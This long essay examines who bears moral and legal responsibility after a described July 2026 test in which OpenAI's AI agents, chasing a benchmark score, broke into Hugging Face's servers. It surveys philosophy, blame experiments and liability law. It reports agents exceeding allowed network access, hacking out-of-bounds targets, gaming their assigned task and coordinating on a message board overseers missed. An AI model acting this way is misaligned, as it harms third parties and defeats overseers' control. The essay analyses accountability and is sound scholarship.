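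Supervision doesn't always fall to the same people. In 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted "some responsibility". A few months later a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, and Tesla stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". To decide such cases, Nyholm would ask who was supervising the machine, who could stop it, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to watch it and who understood roughly how it worked. Ownership and official roles matter too.

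For the July intrusion, the answer to each of these questions is OpenAI. Nyholm concedes that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots, but OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time, and it began to do so once it noticed what was happening. It was therefore still the agents' supervisor when they attacked, even if it wasn't watching them.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that current AI systems have supervised agency but denies that people who use them are collaborating with them. That seems right about what happened in July, since nobody at OpenAI was working with the agents on an attack. But this does little to reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because people can be responsible for what they use as well as for what they do with a partner.

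de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a more serious difficulty. Sometimes several people are involved with a machine but are not clearly working together. Suppose a hospital runs a model from one company with tools from another, under instructions that its own staff wrote. Nyholm's questions might then have several different answers. The hospital could stop the model, the developer would understand it best, and perhaps nobody would have agreed to watch it. It would be wrong to conclude that nobody is responsible, since several parties may each have been careless. But it could be very hard to work out who should have done what, and each would have a reason to point to the others.

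### Decisions that no single employee made

Failings within a single company can also make it hard to blame any individual there. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Prosecutors charged seven of the operator's employees with manslaughter, but the case collapsed. The prosecutors had to show that the danger had been obvious to the defendants, and communication in the company was so poor that they could not prove the defendants knew of earlier ferries sailing with their doors open.

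Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Staff had noticed the agents' message board but, according to the company, its significance was not apparent to the leaders of the incident response. Everyone may have acted reasonably on what they personally knew. In that case, if only individuals can be responsible, nobody would be to blame for a decision that looks careless in light of everything they knew between them.

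In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that some organised groups are moral agents and can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. He suggests this may avoid responsibility gaps in some cases where blaming individuals is not enough. In earlier work, he and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible: it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge its options, and have control over which one it takes. On 7 July OpenAI met all three. The relevant knowledge was scattered among its teams, but it can't easily use that as an excuse, because a company can decide how information moves between its own staff.

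List and Pettit also showed how a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a company may resume a test only if its network is secure, its monitoring is good enough and its agents are likely to follow instructions. Three managers vote on each condition, and the company follows the majority.

| | Network secure? | Monitoring good enough? | Agents likely to obey? | Would this manager resume? |
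|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | It resumes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the test goes ahead even though every manager thinks it shouldn't. There is no evidence that OpenAI decided this way. But the example shows that "the company decided" can be literally true when no employee made that decision, so the phrase isn't always a way to avoid naming someone.

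*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018) objects that holding a group responsible as a single agent isn't really collective responsibility, because it treats the group as one more individual. That may be a good objection to the label, but it doesn't weaken the critics' case, because they want to hold OpenAI responsible as a single large agent.

A more practical worry is that blaming the company can hide its managers' responsibility. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* (2023) gives the example of BP, which was to blame for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That doesn't settle whether any particular employee was to blame too, as we should expect if blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. Tracing also works inside a company, because someone may have known that warnings weren't reaching the right people and done nothing.

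A company is an artificial agent that can bear responsibility, and List (2021) suggested that some AI systems resemble such group agents and could also have a form of moral and legal responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez had already argued, in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019), that companies and AI systems are too different to support this conclusion. One difference is that people can fine a company, question its directors and make it change its rules, while a model has no money and no control over its own training.

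List doesn't excuse developers, however. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers designed it to be moral or if someone had agreed to take on the liability. The comment argues that the demand for moral AI is too strict, and that such agreements can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. If so, the company must be responsible independently of any agreement.

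The line between a company and its AI systems may also become less clear. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers groups whose members include both people and AI systems. A developer might one day let a model decide which security alerts its staff see. If the model dismissed a serious alert, it would be odd for the company to call this an outsider's act, since the company gave the model that job.

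### Where a gap could still open

Matthias's responsibility gap still exists in one narrow case, when a careful developer's system causes a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody deserves blame then, but the developer should still explain itself and may have to pay for the harm.

Loss of control would be more worrying. If a system kept running after its developer had tried to shut it down, people could still blame the developer for building it, but nobody could make it stop. Assigning responsibility, however fairly, can't solve that problem, which is a good reason to care more about control than about blame, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do.

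*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility gaps into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The July case most clearly left an epistemic gap, meaning a gap in knowledge. Outsiders don't know who approved the return to testing on 7 July, what those people had heard about the message board, or whether anyone objected. The agents' autonomy doesn't make these questions hard to answer. An investigator with a subpoena could look for the answers, which are probably in OpenAI's records and its staff's memories.

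## Experiments on how people divide blame between an AI and a company

Readers can blame an AI more without blaming its developer less, but they may treat blame as a fixed total. If they do, a human-like description of the AI could lead them to blame the developer less, as critics of words like "rogue" expect.

Experiments have produced three different results, depending on what the researchers changed and how they asked about blame. Sometimes blame moved from the company to the AI, as critics predict. Sometimes people blamed the AI more and the company as much as before. And sometimes blame moved from one human party to another, for instance from the person who used the AI to the company that made it.

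There is good evidence that people blame a machine more when it seems human-like or independent. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. People also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if this behaviour contributed nothing to the task. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI systems than to supervised ones, although they largely thought the systems were unaware of what they were doing. It is less clear how this affects the blame people put on the humans.

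### A picture made by a tool or by an artist

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500. The French art collective that sold it told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". The collective kept all the money and shared none with a 19-year-old programmer whose published code it had apparently reused.

This case led to an experiment that changed only the description of an AI system. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 people a story about a similar artwork. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist with human qualities. Participants then rated how responsible each party was: the AI, the artist who trained it, the curator who picked the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose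 work supplied the training material. They also divided $400,000 among the humans, as an award if the picture had sold well or as a fine if it had broken copyright law.

People who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) They held the human artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible, each by 0.3 to 0.4. Money shifted more, by about 0.6 away from the artist and 0.5 towards the technologist. The results were similar for awards and fines.

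The human-like description led participants to assign less responsibility to the AI's user and more to the technologist, whose role is closest to an AI developer's. This makes sense, since someone who builds an artist seems to have done more than someone who builds a paintbrush. If the same holds for harmful AI agents, calling them rogue would reduce the blame on the businesses that use them and increase the blame on the company that made them. This experiment can't predict the effect on OpenAI in July, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

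### Blame that has to add up to 100%

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the best evidence for the critics. In one of its experiments, 101 people read about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was called Tony, liked playing the guitar, had "situational awareness" and could "make intentional decisions". The others read about an algorithm with no such qualities. Everyone then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties.

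In an earlier experiment with 163 people, Joo used stories about an AI that gave scarce vaccines to high-status people or censored important news. The human-like version of the AI was described as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who had a dog and loved Star Wars. This time people rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

| Party | Separate ratings, plain AI | Separate ratings, human-like AI | Shares of 100%, plain AI | Shares of 100%, human-like AI |
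|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company's AI management team | Not rated | Not rated | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

When the shares of blame had to total 100%, the company's share fell by about six percentage points. When people could answer freely, they blamed the human-like AI more but didn't blame the company any less. Their blame ratings for the company were slightly higher, though the difference could easily be chance.

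The fall in the company's share is also weak evidence. Joo used a one-tailed test, which tests for a change only in the predicted direction, and the result would not have been statistically significant in an ordinary two-tailed test. If the real effect is as large as the one she found, an experiment of this size would detect it with a two-tailed test only about four times in ten. Even in the human-like version, people assigned more than half the responsibility to the company and its management team combined, and only a tenth to the AI.

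Asking participants to divide 100% of the blame may be a poor way to measure what they think, because anyone who assigns more to the AI has to assign less to somebody else. But some real decisions have a similar constraint. A jury may have to divide fault into percentages, and an article of a few hundred words can't discuss everyone's conduct at length.

### Customers who forgive a dull algorithm

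*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), a marketing study, found that consumers were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had made a damaging mistake than when a person had. They were less forgiving if the algorithm was human-like, used machine learning, or did a task that people think needs human judgement or interaction.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi ran eight experiments, one of which measured real donations to charity. They argue that people see less of a mind in an algorithm than in an employee, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and react less harshly to the brand. On this account, the more people blame the algorithm, the more they also blame the company.

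Critics of human-like language predict the opposite. If the finding applies to AI developers, a company that wants to protect itself should describe its failed system as boring software. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns companies that if they give their algorithms human qualities, they should expect a worse reaction when something goes wrong.

The main result still gives critics some support, because a company does better if people think a machine, rather than an employee, made the mistake. But in these experiments the machine really had made the mistake. To test whether a company can escape blame through its choice of words, researchers would have to describe the same mistake in two ways.

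### When people can't blame the machine

Courts can't make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to shift that blame to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 199 Americans acting as jurors would do this. Each judged two of four cases, involving a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, then divided it again after the researchers told them that the AI could not legally bear any.

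About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript but moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First person, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second person, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
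| Third person, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first person gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second increased all the others' shares in proportion. The third blamed the deployer less than before, even though the AI's share was now available to reassign, and blamed the victim much more.

In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. The figure is 27% without people like the second juror, who kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions. Which figure is the better estimate depends on whether the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer often must for an employee.

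This is the closest thing to direct evidence that blaming an AI can benefit a company. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and wrote, "I also wouldn’t put separate blame on Z Inc.", the company behind it. Others reasoned the opposite way. One thought the AI could delete files only if its deployer's settings allowed it, and another wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

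But Nguyen, Xu and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, and they let every participant blame it at first, so their results don't show how participants would have judged the deployer if blaming the AI had never been an option. How much the jurors blamed the AI in the cases was also only weakly correlated (about 0.1) with whether they thought the AI systems they use every day can plan or feel, so people apparently don't need to think of AI as human-like to blame it.

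Even without human-like language, blame can fall on somebody other than the company. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would therefore do too little about faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed.

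Treating blame for a machine as a substitute for blame of its maker is also risky. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues report that *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) separated people's attitudes to blaming AI systems from their judgements of designers and users. They also describe other work by Lima's group, which found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines and expected developers to pay more.

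### An AI agent and a careless developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran the experiments closest to the July intrusion, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They gave British and American participants a story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Versions of the story differed in what the user had asked for and, in one experiment, in what the developer had done. Roughly 50 to 80 people read each version and rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

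| Version of the story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not rated |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not rated |
| The AI seeks power and chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not rated |
| The user orders the hack, after the developer saw the danger in tests and released the AI anyway | 88 | 49 | 78 |
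| The AI chooses to hack, after the developer failed to test it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose to hack than when it followed orders. But they blamed it no more when it was also seeking power for itself. The power-seeking AI is the closest of these to what most people would call a rogue AI, so saying that an AI has its own goals may add little blame once readers know it chose its own methods. However, the story in which the AI chose to hack but did not seek power already used strong language, saying that it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Carro and Lagnado did not compare that story with a drier account of the same events.

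The result in the last row of the table counts against the concealment argument. The story presents the AI as the one that decided, but people still blamed the developer more. They also judged the developer about as harshly for failing to test properly as for ignoring a test result, so a company might gain little by not looking for problems.

These readers had been told what the developer did wrong. The critics worry mainly about readers who never hear of it. We can't learn from these experiments how those readers would judge the developer, because the researchers didn't ask about a developer in the versions without one.

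When the story included a careless developer, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36, while the AI's changed little. The user's blame fell even though the new version also had him go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. People seem to have moved blame from one human to another, although their ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

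Another experiment gives critics better support. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, apparently because more machines were mentioned. But the user had made an innocent request, and a company that had ignored warnings might not benefit in the same way. It would be worth testing whether readers blame OpenAI less when they hear of "1,200 agents" than when they hear of a model that the company ran 1,200 times.

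### How far the results support the critics

The experiments that measured blame for humans sort as follows:

| What happened to blame | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| It moved from the company to the AI | Joo, when shares had to total 100% |
| The AI gained blame and the company kept its own | Joo, when people rated each party separately |
| It moved among humans | Epstein and colleagues, from artist to technologist; Carro and Lagnado, from the user when a careless developer appeared |

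Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that making an algorithm human-like made people judge the company more harshly, which doesn't fit any of these. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found that blame people had first put on the AI often shifted to a user or a victim, but this happened after the rules changed, not the description.

Human-like language may protect users from blame, and it may reduce a company's share when people have to divide a fixed total. But it doesn't necessarily protect a developer in other cases.

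The studies also have limits that matter for the July case. Nearly all participants read a short invented story and answered at once, whereas people learned about the intrusion over months from sources that disagreed. Many participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and Joo warns that such samples may be unusually comfortable with technology. The harms were often small, such as a copyright fine or a leaked manuscript. Joo collected her data in early 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, let alone an agent that could work for days. People who know what current agents can do might more readily believe that one acted alone, or might expect more care from the company that built it.

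None of these experiments varied the words "misaligned" or "rogue" by themselves. Carro and Lagnado used "rogue" in one story, where an AI told a man to hack a bank. People gave that AI 57 points of blame, against 26 for an AI in another story that told him only to make money. But the second AI had also done much less, so the difference is almost no evidence of the word's effect.

### An experiment on "misaligned" and "rogue"

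A better test would give people one news report about an intrusion and change only the sentence that introduces it:

| Version | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | During a test, a company's AI models broke into another firm's servers. |
| Rogue | During a test, a company's AI models went rogue and broke into another firm's servers. |
| Misaligned | During a test, a company's misaligned AI models broke into another firm's servers. |
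| Misaligned, with a definition | The same, followed by: "Misaligned" means that the models did not act as their developer intended. |
| Company first | A company ran a test in which its AI models broke into another firm's servers. |

Half the readers of each version would also learn that the company had reduced the models' safeguards and let an earlier test continue after an alert. This would separate the effect of word choice from the effect of omitting the company's decisions, two effects that critics often treat as one problem.

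Asking readers to rate a company's blame reminds them that the company could be to blame. Before asking for that rating, researchers should have readers write down three questions that an official investigation ought to answer. People who don't know which version each reader saw could then count how many of those questions concern the company's decisions. This would test whether the wording directs attention to the model.

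After that, readers would rate separately how much the company, its managers and the models are to blame, and say how large a fine the company should pay, if any. A different group would divide 100% of the blame among them, to test whether Joo's two results hold with a more realistic story. About 400 readers for each opening sentence would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of the sentences. Testing whether a word matters more when the report omits the company's decisions would take considerably more readers.

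Critics would have good evidence if people who read the "rogue" version asked fewer questions about the company, or assigned it less blame on the separate scales, than people who read the plain version. Their case against "misaligned" would be much weaker if that word had no such effect. If it had that effect only when undefined, writers could keep the word and explain it. And if the paragraph about the company's decisions changed people's answers far more than any opening sentence did, critics would do better to complain about missing facts than about vocabulary.

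Researchers would need to repeat the test with journalists, lawyers and legislative staff, because the critics' argument also applies to investigators. People who question companies for a living may be less easily distracted by words like "misaligned" or "rogue", but they also decide which questions a company has to answer.

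## Who is legally liable when an AI acts on its own

A company can be blamed for harm its AI causes without being legally liable for it. To get compensation, a victim has to show that a legal rule covers the harm, and the rules differ in how much the AI's independence matters.

### Four routes to compensation

In the simplified case from earlier, a company switches off a safeguard, and its AI agent then breaks into another firm and does $1 million of damage without anyone telling it to. The victim would probably sue under tort law, the part of civil law that covers harm even when the parties have no contract. In most of the United States, there are four main ways to bring such a claim.

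| Route | What the victim must prove | Whether "the AI did it by itself" helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a kind of harm that it should have foreseen | Sometimes, as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm |
| Vicarious liability | An employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a legal wrong while doing the job | Yes, because the law doesn't treat an AI as an employee |
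| Product liability | A product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | Not much, because the unexpected behaviour may be the defect |
| Strict liability | The company was doing something the law treats as exceptionally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | No, if the court accepts that the activity is that dangerous |

A victim would ordinarily sue for negligence, which is hard to prove. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, wrote in late July 2026 that a victim would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model. Even developers can't verify that a model is aligned, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had relaxed its models' safeguards, but he doubted that doing so was unreasonable,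 given what OpenAI knew and what it could learn from the test.

Weil wrote a month before OpenAI published its technical report. A lawyer could now point to OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over the package server. A jury would only have to ask whether a careful company would have resumed so soon, which doesn't require a theory of how to align a model. The negligence case against OpenAI is therefore stronger than Weil thought, but mainly because OpenAI disclosed so much. Hugging Face's own analysis of more than 17,000 events had not identified the model behind them, so the victim of a more secretive company might not know whom to sue.

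Negligence law also protects people and property better than it protects income. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares the July intrusion to an industrial accident because the harm fell on a company that had never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests. (Mogull slightly overstates this by saying the two companies had no relationship, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer.) But in 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near Aliso Canyon could not recover in negligence for income they lost after a long gas leak drove away thousands of residents, because the leak had not damaged their property. A hacked firm has a better claim because the intruder was inside its systems, though a court might still regard some of its costs as purely financial.

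Product liability often doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it applies only to products. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the agents, and it was running the models itself when they attacked. It could argue that it was conducting an internal experiment, not selling a product. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

### Hacking laws written for human hackers

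The main federal computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorization, and it lets some victims sue for their losses. Some of its offences punish damage that an intruder caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the intruder meant to get in. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's systems.

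If a human hacker had noted that the target was out of bounds before attacking it, as some of the agents did, that would be strong evidence of intent. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but no settled rule does the same for an AI agent's written reasoning. Courts can also treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. OpenAI monitored its research runs poorly, but that isn't evidence that it was trying not to find out.

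California's hacking law is a little wider. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it, so a company can break it even if no employee accesses the system directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relies on this wording in a suit against OpenAI.

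LASST still has to show knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises its allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of rogue agents were running amok. The word "rogue" makes the company look worse here, because the accusation is that OpenAI knew about the agents and failed to rein them in. The public record supports part of this. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had broken into OpenAI's own server. But OpenAI says it learned only on 20 July that its agents had been inside Hugging Face. LASST may therefore have to persuade the court that it is enough for OpenAI to have known its agents were likely to break in somewhere.

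Les Leopold, in a column for Common Dreams, wants federal prosecutors to test the question in court. If current law fails, he would amend it so that companies and their executives can't escape punishment by delegating illegal acts to a machine. He calls misalignment "the euphemism for out of control" and thinks one serious prosecution could change the industry almost overnight.

Prison is a harsh penalty for something a person neither intended nor knew about, and criminal law rarely imposes it in such cases. Legislators could avoid this problem by making it a crime to recklessly run a system that is likely to break into other people's computers. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the company's executives knew about the danger when they started or resumed a test, and the AI's state of mind wouldn't matter.

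### If an AI were an employee

Weil notes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable, however carefully it had hired, trained and instructed him. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". An AI system is not an employee and has no legal duties to break, so the rule does not make the company liable for what the system does. The victim must instead prove that people at the company were careless.

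Weil then supposes that the law did give AI systems such duties. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, but usually not for those committed for the employee's own purposes. In his example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to assault a romantic rival.

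Weil thinks the July agents were like the rough bouncer. They pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, a high score, by unlawful means that OpenAI's rules for its models forbade. OpenAI would probably have to pay. But Weil thinks a developer would probably not be liable if its model pursued a goal that it had picked up in training and that the developer never intended, since the model would be acting on its own agenda.

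Under such a rule, liability could depend on the kind of misalignment. A developer would usually be liable for a model that cheated at its assigned task, but might not be for one that had learned the wrong goal. The further a model departed from its developer's purposes, the less likely the developer would be to be held liable. Companies would then have a financial reason to call their models "rogue", because the label would serve as a legal defence.

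Judges would also have to work out what a model was trying to do. This was hard even in July, when researchers had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents that sacrificed their own scores to help the group had abandoned their jobs, and Hugging Face's lawyers could reply that those agents were helping other agents do the same job.

The comparison with the bouncer fails as a defense of the developer, because the developer trained the model that acquired the unwanted goal, whereas the nightclub did not make its bouncer jealous. It seems odd to excuse the developer because its own training of the model went wrong.

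Some courts have used a broader test for human employees, which would avoid this result. In 1968, a federal appeals court held the US government liable after a drunken sailor returned to his Coast Guard ship in a dry dock and turned some valves, flooding the dock. He wasn't trying to serve his employer, but the court found that harm by sailors coming back from a night out was a characteristic risk of the government's activity. Models with unintended goals are at least as characteristic a risk of AI development.

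### Wild animals and dynamite

Under Weil's preferred rule, a developer would be liable for harm its model caused, whatever the model's goals and however careful the developer had been. Someone who keeps a tiger is already liable in this way if it mauls a visitor, however good the cage was. The law applies the same rule to a few other activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives and crop dusting. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs with them. OpenAI's models broke into another company even though OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained the models to follow them and restricted their network access.

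Traditionally, a dog's owner was strictly liable for a bite only if she knew the dog was dangerous, although many US states have since dropped that condition. If courts applied the traditional rule to AI models, OpenAI could have argued before 5 July that it didn't know how its agents behaved. It could hardly have argued this when it restarted the tests on 7 July.

Strict liability doesn't help if the harm is larger than the company can pay. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance from the time they use a model internally, or even earlier, since the July intrusion happened before any release. For risks too large to insure, he suggests punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts would scale them to the uninsurable risk the company imposed on others.

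Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The public would bear the other $900 billion, an average of $900 million per test. Suppose the test also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. If a court charged the company an extra $9 billion after each small accident, the charge would also average $900 million per test, and the company would face the whole cost of the risk.

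With only $1 million of actual damage, that charge would be 9,000 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Courts have sometimes considered harm that could have happened, but nobody knows how to measure the 1 in 1,000 chance. Weil accepts that the danger in July may have been small, since the agents seemed to be pursuing only the benchmark, but argues that once they were out, their narrow goal was the only remaining barrier.

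Weil also describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would hold somebody liable whenever an AI system did something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it. If neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would pay, however careful it had been. This would settle who is liable in the earlier example of a hospital that uses one company's model with another company's tools, if courts could tell whether the hospital or the tool company had been careless. But it would be harsh on a developer whose freely available model had passed through many hands.

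Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar proposal, comparing advanced AI to dynamite and nuclear waste. He relies on what the companies themselves say, which is that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If that is true, he asks why a court shouldn't treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, for which people are liable however careful they were. The descriptions that Klonick considers advertising could then count against the companies in court.

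Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the loss between themselves. Suppose a court finds the host 80% responsible for a $1 million loss and the customer 20%, and the customer goes bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from the host. If each owed only its own share, the victim would get $800,000.

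Porcaro admits that the argument might fail. Courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, but the July intrusion involved data and credentials. He thinks that judges could stretch the rule, especially if a hack caused physical harm, or that state legislatures could change it.

Courts also consider how common an activity is. Mogull compares every organisation that runs agents with access to its systems to the operator of a small chemical plant, but a court may be reluctant to call something so many organisations do exceptionally dangerous. It would have more reason for that reluctance with ordinary business use than with running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test with the classifiers off.

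The more serious difficulty is that strict liability depends on a danger that reasonable care can't remove. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical, acrylonitrile, in a railway car that leaked. The judges chose negligence as the rule because they thought careful handling could have prevented the leak. A defendant could use the same reasoning against Weil and Porcaro by quoting the critics who say that basic engineering would have prevented the July intrusion. The critics' account helps a victim prove negligence but makes strict liability harder to establish. The claim that nobody can reliably contain such models supports strict liability but makes negligence harder to prove.

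Strict liability would give developers more reason to test dangerous abilities safely than to stop testing them. Developers might object that it would discourage these tests, which the public needs. But they would also have to pay for harm after release, and skipping tests would make that harm more likely.

### Laws that bar the excuse

The California Legislature took a more modest step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. The law leaves the four routes as they are but removes one defense. When a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused the plaintiff harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

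The law still lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". So a company can't tell a court that it owes nothing because its agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. In a negligence case, the foreseeability argument may be more useful. A company can also blame a careless user or the victim's own poor security. Against Hugging Face, for example, a defendant might cite its users' leaked credentials. In the jury experiment described earlier, some people moved the AI's share of the blame onto the victim.

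These exceptions seem to answer an objection from industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, reports that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The analysis describes no exceptions in the bill, but the final text protects all three kinds of evidence.

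Plaintiffs must still prove their case under AB 316. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever won by arguing that the AI acted alone. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters described the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed should be the law. AB 316 therefore does little to solve LASST's main problem, which is that the hacking law requires it to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Removing one of OpenAI's defences doesn't supply that proof.

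Utah had passed a narrower rule in 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. That covers a shop whose chatbot deceives a customer, but not an agent that breaks into another company's servers. A person who intentionally causes generative AI to commit a crime can also be guilty of that crime under Utah law, but this doesn't cover hacking that nobody intended.

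The best-known case of a company blaming its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. The tribunal held that it makes "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee records.

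The Air Canada case shows the excuse failing, but it doesn't settle much about the July attack. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot was speaking for the airline to a customer on the airline's website, while OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hadn't asked them for anything. The tribunal also relied on ordinary negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

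The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's argument. Under the directive, the maker of his robot dog could not escape liability to the injured child by saying that the dog had taught itself to gallop.

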